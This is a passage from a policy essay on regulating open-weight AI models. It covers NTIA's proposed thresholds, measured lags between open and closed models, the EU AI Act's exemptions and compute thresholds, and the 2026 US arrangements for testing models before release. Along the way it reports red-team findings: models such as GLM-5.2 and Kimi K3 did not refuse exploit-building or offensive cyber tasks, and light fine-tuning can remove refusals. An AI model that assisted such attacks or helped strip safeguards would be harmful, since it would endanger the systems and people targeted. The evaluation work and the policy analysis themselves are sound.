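NTIA planned to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For each risk, officials would choose indicators in advance, set a threshold for each and list the responses to consider once an indicator crossed its threshold. Some indicators would be technical, such as how well AI agents can act on the world outside the computer. Others would be social, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone can buy the ingredients of a weapon.

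The most important evidence would be leading indicators of what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA's main indicator was the capability of closed models, because open models had tended to match them within months or years. It therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models, or require them where it had the authority. It also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one.

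An appendix showed how this could work for the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. The two indicators were the least training a person would need to build the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. The table gives the responses officials would consider for each combination. "Models" means restricting certain kinds of model, "materials" means restricting the sale of certain materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models.

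| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's graduate | Master's graduate | Doctoral graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
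| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

NTIA offered the table as an illustration and did not recommend its thresholds. Still, adopting such a table would partly address the complaint that "balance" can justify anything, because officials would have to explain any departure from it. The table also shows that restricting weights is often only one of several possible responses. If a model enabled people with a master's degree to make a weapon from lightly regulated materials, tighter rules on those materials might work as well, and universities and companies could keep using the model.

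The evidence would be hard to gather in time. Finding out what an average adult can do with a model takes something like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and open models had probably caught up with the closed ones it tested by the time its results appeared.

If officials decided to restrict a model, they could forbid all public access, allow access only through an interface, require a licence before release, limit the weights to vetted users, or order hosting sites not to carry them. NTIA thought existing export law might provide some of these powers and that Congress might have to provide others. Other measures would not restrict the weights, such as better filters for fraudulent emails and stronger defences for systems that attackers might target.

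NTIA advised officials to consider restriction only once a model has crossed the thresholds and its marginal risks "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefits. This approach permits release by default and has a public body gather the evidence.

### After January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. NTIA had already delivered its report, but Congress had not enacted the recommendations, so no agency had a legal duty to carry them out.

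NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. Some of this monitoring continued after the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and CAISI has since evaluated several Chinese open models. In a May 2026 report, it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine tests. Some of the tests were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report suggested a gap of about two months.

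These evaluations are useful, but they can come too late to affect a release. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the published weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. It finished the evaluation on 8 July, 22 days after the release. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component. The findings could still help defenders and buyers.

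The last step of NTIA's plan, acting on the evidence, is largely missing. Neither evaluation sets a threshold for a government response. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can issue guidelines but can't make them binding, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The government's 2026 voluntary tests also exclude open-weight models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published some of its results.

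### How much warning officials get

Monitoring can prevent harm from a release only if officials can act before the developer publishes the weights. How far open models lag behind closed ones is a rough measure of how long officials have. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests.

For computer attacks, the most detailed figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

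AISI also measured how far each model could get, without human help, through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The whole attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI summarizes the results as a lag of four to seven months, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on this test. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for computer attacks.

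| Published | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, average | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Computer attacks, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
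| July 2026 | Computer attacks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Computer attacks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and it concludes that the gap in this field has since narrowed. It bases this conclusion on only two newer models, which are fairly weak evidence of a trend. Epoch's later figure for GLM-5.3 comes from different tests but does not suggest further narrowing.

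Officials would be wise to plan for the shorter lags. If they expect eight months and get four, the weights will be public before they act, whereas preparing too early wastes only some effort. An open model might also acquire a single dangerous skill much sooner than the average lag suggests. And the measured lags cover only what open models have already achieved. On another index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older, but it scored 51 when the best closed model of the time scored 60. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, therefore distinguishes the lag at a given level of ability from the distance to the frontier. Nobody yet knew how long open models would take to gain those nine points. AISI similarly says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the large jumps in attacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

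Four months is very little time for a government to act. NTIA published its report five months after its request for comments and nine months after Biden signed the order. If officials started such a study when a dangerous skill first appeared in a closed model, an open model would probably have the same skill before they finished. They can use the warning only if they have already chosen the thresholds and have the legal power to act. Testing closed models before release would give them a little more time.

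Officials had a warning about Kimi K3 but no such power. CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's model before the company published its weights and found it better at computer attacks than GLM-5.2. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the joint assessment came four days before the planned release and that the model's safeguards had failed to block offensive operations. Moonshot released the model in late July anyway, and neither government had authority over a company in Beijing. The US government might have ordered American hosting sites to refuse the file, a measure NTIA had listed, but it would have needed the power to do so in advance, and people could have downloaded the model elsewhere.

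Warning can still help when nobody can stop a release. AISI treats the lag mainly as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable open ones. Attacks will probably also become cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. A large bank can do a lot to protect itself in four to seven months, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff may manage very little, even with a longer warning.

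### When a restriction is hard to undo

The two-period example assumes that a country that waits and then releases a safe model loses only the first period's benefit. NTIA warned that restrictions could drive talent and investment to more permissive countries and strengthen rivals. Lifting the restrictions later might not bring that talent and investment back.

To include this loss in the example, suppose that half of the model's users switch permanently to foreign models during the delay, which cuts the second period's benefit from 10 to 5. Waiting is then worth 5(1 − p), and the limit on p rises from 1/7 to 1/5. If all the users leave, waiting is worth nothing and the limit is 1/4, the same as for officials who choose between release now and no release at all. That is the highest the limit can go if the loss is confined to this one model.

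The delay could also drive away developers, and losing them could outweigh the danger of the release. If their other models would have been worth 20 to the country, the limit would be 3/7. Officials would then approve some releases that do more harm than good in order to keep an industry. This could be rational if they were sure of that figure. But anyone who wants fewer rules can claim that companies will leave, and NTIA gave no estimate of how many would.

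The size of the loss probably depends on the restriction. A developer that has to hold back one model for three months can sell access through an interface in the meantime and has little reason to move abroad. A permanent ban on publishing advanced weights would give it a much stronger reason. If the restriction were lifted, some users could return quickly, but a company that had fine-tuned a foreign model would have to repeat that work. Rebuilding research groups that have broken up may take years, and may never happen, but it is still easier than recovering every copy of a published model.

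NTIA thought restrictions on particular classes of model would do less harm than broad ones. Legislators could also give a restriction an expiry date, so it ends unless officials produce evidence for renewing it. A developer thinking of moving abroad would then know when the restriction might end.

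## Thresholds and exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, allows developers to publish model weights without a permit. Legislators placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, lifted some of those duties for open models, and restored them for the most capable open models. The European Commission's *Article 1* states that the law aims to encourage people to use AI they can trust, protect the public's health, safety and basic rights from harm from AI, and support innovation. It ranks neither protection nor innovation above the other, so for open models the ranking has to come from the thresholds and exemptions in later articles.

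### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a product people can use, such as a chatbot, and usually contains a model. Article 2(12), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, exempts "AI systems released under free and open source licences" from the Act. The exemption does not apply if the system is high-risk (a program that ranks job applicants, for instance) or falls under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

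A volunteer who publishes a free recipe-sorting program can therefore ignore the Act, but a company that publishes the weights of a large language model can't, because a separate chapter covers general-purpose models and its exemption is smaller. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that favour open source, only two of which reduce the duties in that chapter.

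The European Commission enforces the chapter through its AI Office. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that much computation. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

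A company that uploads such a model for download in the EU as part of its business has placed it on the EU market, even if it charges nothing and has no offices in the EU. The company, not the hosting site, is then the model's "provider" and has a provider's duties.

### Duties lifted and duties kept

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for providers. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities on how they trained and tested the model, and they must explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

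Providers of open models are exempt from three of these duties unless the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model that qualifies | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
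| EU representative, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

Legislators explained the exemptions in the recitals, the paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. In recital 102, which the European Commission quotes, they argued that open models help research, innovation and growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use is already transparent. *Recital 104*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the exemptions to transparency-related duties and excludes models with systemic risk. The copyright policy and training-data summary remain mandatory because, as the Commission points out, an open release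 may reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

The transparency argument for the exemption is only partly convincing. Anyone who has the weights can test the model, but nobody can tell from them how the developer trained it or what the developer's own tests found. The documentation that the exemption waives would have given the authorities both. They probably lose little if the model is far behind the frontier.

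### What counts as free and open-source

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's architecture and information on its use, including its capabilities and limitations, along with the weights. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence, such as research-only use, a ban on redistribution, or an extra licence for companies with more than a certain number of users. A licence may still require users to credit the authors and to share modified versions on the same terms.

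Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption, because its licence requires large companies that offer the model as a service to sign a separate agreement. That clause closely resembles the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms, although anyone can download the weights for free. Amazon's Ergo is harder to judge, because its acceptable use policy may consist of safety terms. The Commission allows those if they are proportionate to a significant risk and do not unfairly target particular groups. It would presumably accept a ban on using a model to attack hospitals, but not a ban on using it to build a rival product.

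Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The Commission treats several indirect charges the same way, including support that users must buy and advertising on the only site where people can get the model. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the developer does it strictly for security. A company can still sell optional extras, such as technical help or a premium version, as long as the free model works without them.

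These conditions have little to do with danger, since a licence clause aimed at large cloud companies does not make a model more harmful. The exemption mainly rewards releases that others can build on freely. The Commission lets a developer verify users before they download a model, provided the developer does not discriminate, for example by country of origin. But the first verified user may pass the file to anyone, because the exemption also requires that users be free to redistribute the model. Verification would therefore keep careless criminals out for a while but would hardly hinder determined ones.

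### Counting to 10²⁵

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes this when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is 100 times the one normally used to classify a model as general-purpose, and a tenth of California's threshold.

Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights the model uses for each token × the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with about two to produce an output (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the weights should change.

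| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost four times as much |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | A third as much |

Llama uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is larger, with 671 billion weights, but it uses only a small share of them for each token and took less than a tenth of the computation to train. The law presumes systemic risk for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported better results for its model than for Llama on most tests. Both models came out before the rules applied, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

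An official who knows only that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights can't tell whether it passes the threshold either. If the model used all of its weights for every token, it would pass after training on about 0.6 trillion tokens, a small fraction of what Llama received. If it used 50 billion weights per token, it would need about 33 trillion tokens.

The formula covers the main training run, but the European Commission also wants providers to count the computation they used to generate training data that isn't public, including data they later discarded. They may leave out testing, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the parent model whose outputs they used. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, uses 10²⁴ to generate answers with it, and trains a smaller model on those answers with 2 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10²⁴,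 well below the threshold, although it learned much of what it can do from a model far above it.

Estimates may also be wrong by up to 30%, so a provider who honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ might actually have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. The margin makes no difference to either model in the table, but it could for a developer that plans its training to stop just below the threshold.

### Who has to prove what

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can know this before training finishes, because companies reserve computing power in advance. In its notification, the provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply evidence. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. This makes sense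 for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

Missing evidence therefore counts against the provider, as it would under a safety limit. But the classification only imposes duties and doesn't prohibit release, so the provider can publish the weights without prior approval.

Below the threshold, the duties apply only if the Commission designates the model. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the Commission needs time to notice that a model trained below the threshold is dangerous, the weights may already be on thousands of disks when the duty to reduce its risks begins.

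### Meeting Article 55 when copies are out of reach

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the computers that hold it. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life.

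An open developer can test its model before release as thoroughly as a closed one can. After release, it can still run new tests, collect reports from researchers, look for altered versions on hosting sites and publish a corrected model. But it can't see most misuse or make anyone install the corrected version. The Act can sensibly be read as requiring the developer to do more before publication, such as testing how dangerous the model becomes when fine-tuned for malicious use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the tests show a serious danger that no safeguard would prevent after release, a duty to reduce the risk is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights, although the Act doesn't explicitly prohibit publishing them.

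The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, follows the same logic. Under its safety chapter, signatories are expected to choose safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and that take account of how they will distribute the model. One option is staged access, which can include withholding the weights at first. Signatories must protect the weights against theft only until they publish them, because anyone can download them after that.

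Signing the Code is a convenient way to show compliance, but providers can use other means. The first signatories in August 2025 included Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all published open weights, but not the leading Chinese open-weight developers. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to test its models.

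Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would oblige the developer of an open model to take down its download page, but would not affect copies already downloaded. The Commission does not seem to have used these powers on an open model in any public decision yet. They would be most useful in the weeks between a provider notifying the Commission and releasing the model, when the provider can still build a required safeguard into every copy.

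### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The European Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the computation used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and for DeepSeek-V3 about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other.

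Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training Llama on another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the compute that would make the modifier a provider. Anyone who removes a model's refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning therefore has no provider duties under this chapter, although other laws may apply to what they do with the result. The Commission admits that few modifications now meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

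The Commission chose a relative measure because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation. California's failed bill used a fixed amount. A large modification can also move a model into the stricter class. If a company trained DeepSeek-V3 further with 7 × 10²⁴ operations, it would become a provider, and the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk because the total would reach about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations. For an ordinary model, the modifier has to document only its own changes and data.

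The original provider may still have to account for small modifications. The Commission justifies its rule for models with systemic risk partly by saying that the first provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. By the same reasoning, the provider should be able to foresee small ones, such as removing refusals with little compute, and a risk assessment that ignored them would be hard to defend. The duty would then fall on the provider, which is best able to act before release, and the person who removed the safeguards would bear none of it.

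### What the Omnibus of 2026 changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment postponed many rules for high-risk systems but did not change the open-source exemptions or the 10²⁵ threshold. The changes that matter most to open developers are in other parts of the Act.

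From 2 December 2026, Article 5 bans certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". The general exemption for open systems does not apply to Article 5, so the ban also applies to open image generators.

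Much will depend on what courts consider significant. If a user can disable a generator's filter by deleting one line of code, the developer has probably not done enough. If the user must first fine-tune the model on hundreds of images, the developer may have done enough, even though someone else will soon publish a fine-tuned version. Whoever publishes it would then be offering a system made for the banned purpose.

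Once people start to misuse a system, its provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The legislators gave open-source release as an example. During the debate over SB 1047, developers had objected to duties they could not carry out on other people's copies. The EU addresses this problem by requiring less of developers who have less control. This is fair to a developer that has already published its system, but it also lets developers lighten their later duties by giving up control. The requirement for reliable safeguards at the outset limits that incentive.

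Article 25 may also be difficult for open-weight developers to comply with. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, and the Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines. Moonshot can hardly negotiate with every company that downloads its models, because it will never hear of most of them. A standard document attached to the licence might be enough, and the Commission has time to confirm this before the rule applies, in December 2027 at the earliest.

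### Whether compute measures danger

Critics of the threshold argue that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as developments that undermine the measure. The comparison between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 supports the point about efficiency gains, and the example of the parent model supports the point about distillation. Compute also does not reflect what a model was trained on, so a small model trained on laboratory procedures might help a poisoner more than a large one trained on novels.

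The Commission concedes part of this, calling training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It defends the threshold on the practical ground that developers can estimate compute before training, whereas a test of dangerous skills needs a finished model and some agreement on what to test. The Commission can also designate models that the threshold misses, and the Act requires it to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

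This is a good defence of compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, which is how the Act mostly uses it. But if the threshold misses an open model, designating it after release comes too late for new safeguards to reach every copy. The Commission would need to watch for promising models below 10²⁵ before their developers publish them, and developers don't have to notify it about those models. LexisNexis also describes the Commission as under-resourced. In the Omnibus, legislators wrote that the AI Office should have adequate resources, but they left the funding to the normal budget procedure.

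A further weakness of the standard behind the threshold is that a model can drop out of the class as the frontier advances, even if its own capabilities stay the same. "High impact capabilities" means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. Elsewhere, it explains this partly by saying that society may adapt to more advanced models. That is plausible for software flaws, which people can repair, but a recipe for a pathogen remains just as dangerous when newer models can write better ones.

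Open developers may benefit most from this, because their best models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. A provider whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold could argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept this argument for so short a lag, since it also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. If it routinely accepted the argument, hardly any open model would be classified as having systemic risk, even as open models became more capable. Fixed thresholds for particular capabilities would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which capabilities to include and how to test for them.

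### Whether the duties deter European developers

Supporters of open source make nearly the opposite complaint. The French consultancy inno3 calls the exclusion of open systems "largely formal", because the duties on copyright and training data remain. Those may be the most expensive duties for a small group that assembled its data from many sources, and the published summary of that data gives copyright holders a starting point for finding grounds to sue. Small companies also face a frightening maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. A start-up with €10 million in annual revenue could therefore be fined more than it earns in a year.

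A developer's obligations depend on how much compute it uses for training. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the 10²⁵ threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so very few European developers will train one from scratch. Developers who modify someone else's model nearly always stay below the one-third threshold. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) describes full or partial exemptions for research models and models released under free licences. The €15 million fine is a maximum, and the Commission can reduce fines for providers that have followed the Code.

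A Chinese or American company that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a European one, so the rules do not obviously favour foreign rivals. But they are harder to enforce against a company with no European office, and an open developer below the threshold doesn't have to appoint a representative whom the AI Office could contact. A European company may therefore bear compliance costs that a foreign competitor can avoid by ignoring the rules.

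European companies can become the providers of open models that they only use. Under the guidelines, this happens when a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's release and a European company still builds the model into a product for the EU market. The company would then have to summarize training data it has never seen. It could choose another model, but if the excluded one was far better for the job, the rule would burden the kind of small innovator that the exemptions were meant to help.

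## Exempting open weights from pre-release testing in the United States

The US government's main programme for testing advanced models before release reportedly exempts open-weight models, including the most capable ones. In the EU, by contrast, an open model loses its exemptions once it is capable enough. The US programme began with an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order's title includes both innovation and security, but its text never mentions open weights. Officials added the exemption two months later, in a framework that they showed to companies but not to the public.

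### How a model comes to be covered

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other security and science officials.

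Only skill with computer systems counts towards the threshold. A model that could guide a beginner through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition, whether its weights were open or closed.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will be covered. If it will be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Under the order, this period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The partners' early access is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under another section of the order, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including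 covered models where appropriate.

This procedure suits closed models, which a developer can offer to a few customers first and to more later. It could also work for open models. Z.AI let security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, and an American developer could do the same with the government as one of the partners.

Developers can ignore the procedure without breaking any rule. The order bars using this section to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, a phrase that clearly covers publishing weights. For misuse after release, the order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

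In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration claimed to "strike the right balance between innovation and national security". The order allows release by default, and the government gathers evidence beforehand only if the developer agrees. The order doesn't specify what should happen when a test goes badly.

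### The abandoned draft

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had already invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. The main change was to how long the government could have a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted.

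The length of the review matters for open weights even if officials test only closed models, because those tests show what open models may soon be able to do. Open models now trail closed ones by about four months, so officials who receive a closed model 30 days before release have about five months' warning before an open model matches it. With 90 days, they would have had about seven.

Delaying a release gives officials warning, but it shortens the time the developer has before newer models displace its own. If that time would otherwise be six months, a 90-day delay removes half of it and a 30-day delay removes a sixth. Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise for closed models, provided that officials use the extra month of warning.

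### What companies heard on 4 August

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it in meetings with AI companies the next day. The only accounts of its contents come from people who attended or heard about those meetings, most of whom spoke anonymously. The table compares the order with their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

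| Question | Order of 2 June (published) | Framework (as Axios reported it) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models can be covered? | Those that reach a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| What about open weights? | No mention | Excluded |
| Who is responsible? | The NSA director designates covered models | Officials from several offices review them |
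| How does the government receive a model? | Under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | In a high-security environment, with detailed access logs and limits on employees' use |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |

An official could measure an open model and find that it was covered under the order, but the reported framework's definition includes only closed models, so an open model would not be covered whatever the measurement showed. Axios also reported a clause stating that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

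Other news organizations confirmed the exclusion but described its reach differently. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that open models made by US companies were exempt, and that the framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. A Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, said that Chinese open-weight models would not face the tests either. If both accounts are right, the exemption depends on how a developer releases its model and not on where the developer is based.

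The exemption may be temporary. According to two reports, officials told companies that they were considering adding open models to the testing. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cited people familiar with the meeting. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models might later face review if their capabilities jumped. Neither report gives a threshold for such a jump.

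Even the companies that left the meeting with the most information had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and firms that work with open weights didn't know whether they could volunteer a model for review, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Fortune). An American developer who wanted the government's opinion on an open model before publishing it might therefore have had no clear way to get it.

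### From August to December

The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Its later announcements were about other arrangements, and none of the reported terms changed the exemption.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and board oversight. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

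The force said in October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. On 3 December its members met the accord's signatories and gave the companies until 31 December to hire their auditors and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

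The accord could affect open models in a way the framework does not. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, and the promised controls apply during training as well as deployment, so an auditor could examine an open model before its release. But the companies choose their auditors, and monitoring a model in deployment is of little use once other people are running it on their own machines.

The government can still test open models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but the public now learns less from those tests. CAISI, which the administration has renamed again to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. CAISI's budget is $10 million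 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Whether trailing models need a test

One argument for the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, a gap noted in Politico's report on the framework, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). If new dangers appear first in the most capable models, officials who test those models will see the dangers early and learn little from testing weaker open models later.

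The capability gap between open and closed models is real, but it doesn't justify a separate exemption because a capability threshold already leaves out weak models. Exempting open weights would change the outcome only for open models that reach the threshold, and those models are too capable to be exempted on the grounds that they are weak.

The word "state-of-the-art" makes this worse. Suppose officials set the threshold at 60 on some test. The best closed model scores 70 in April and 80 in August, when an open model reaches 68. The open model is well above the threshold but not state-of-the-art. As long as open models trail, a relative standard would never cover them, even if they could do everything that worried officials a year earlier.

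Testing closed models also gives officials limited information. If they find a dangerous skill in a closed model in April, its developer can still restrict who uses it. If somebody publishes the weights of an open model with the same skill in August, people can use the skill without those restrictions. Testing the open model would show whether its developer had managed to leave the skill out or make it hard to restore, which officials can't learn from the closed model.

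A better defence of the exemption is that it gives developers certainty. The threshold is classified, so a small company can't tell on its own whether its model will reach it. A clear exemption means the company doesn't have to ask. But officials could give most of that certainty by publishing a safe level, such as a score on a public test below which no developer needs to ask.

Open models may also catch up with closed ones too quickly for the delay to protect anyone. In December 2026, after advances in code-breaking, the US government and companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Officials had concluded that AI companies' recent discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reports. It isn't clear when an open model could repeat those discoveries. If it took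 four months, many organizations would probably still be using the old encryption.

### The burden on small developers

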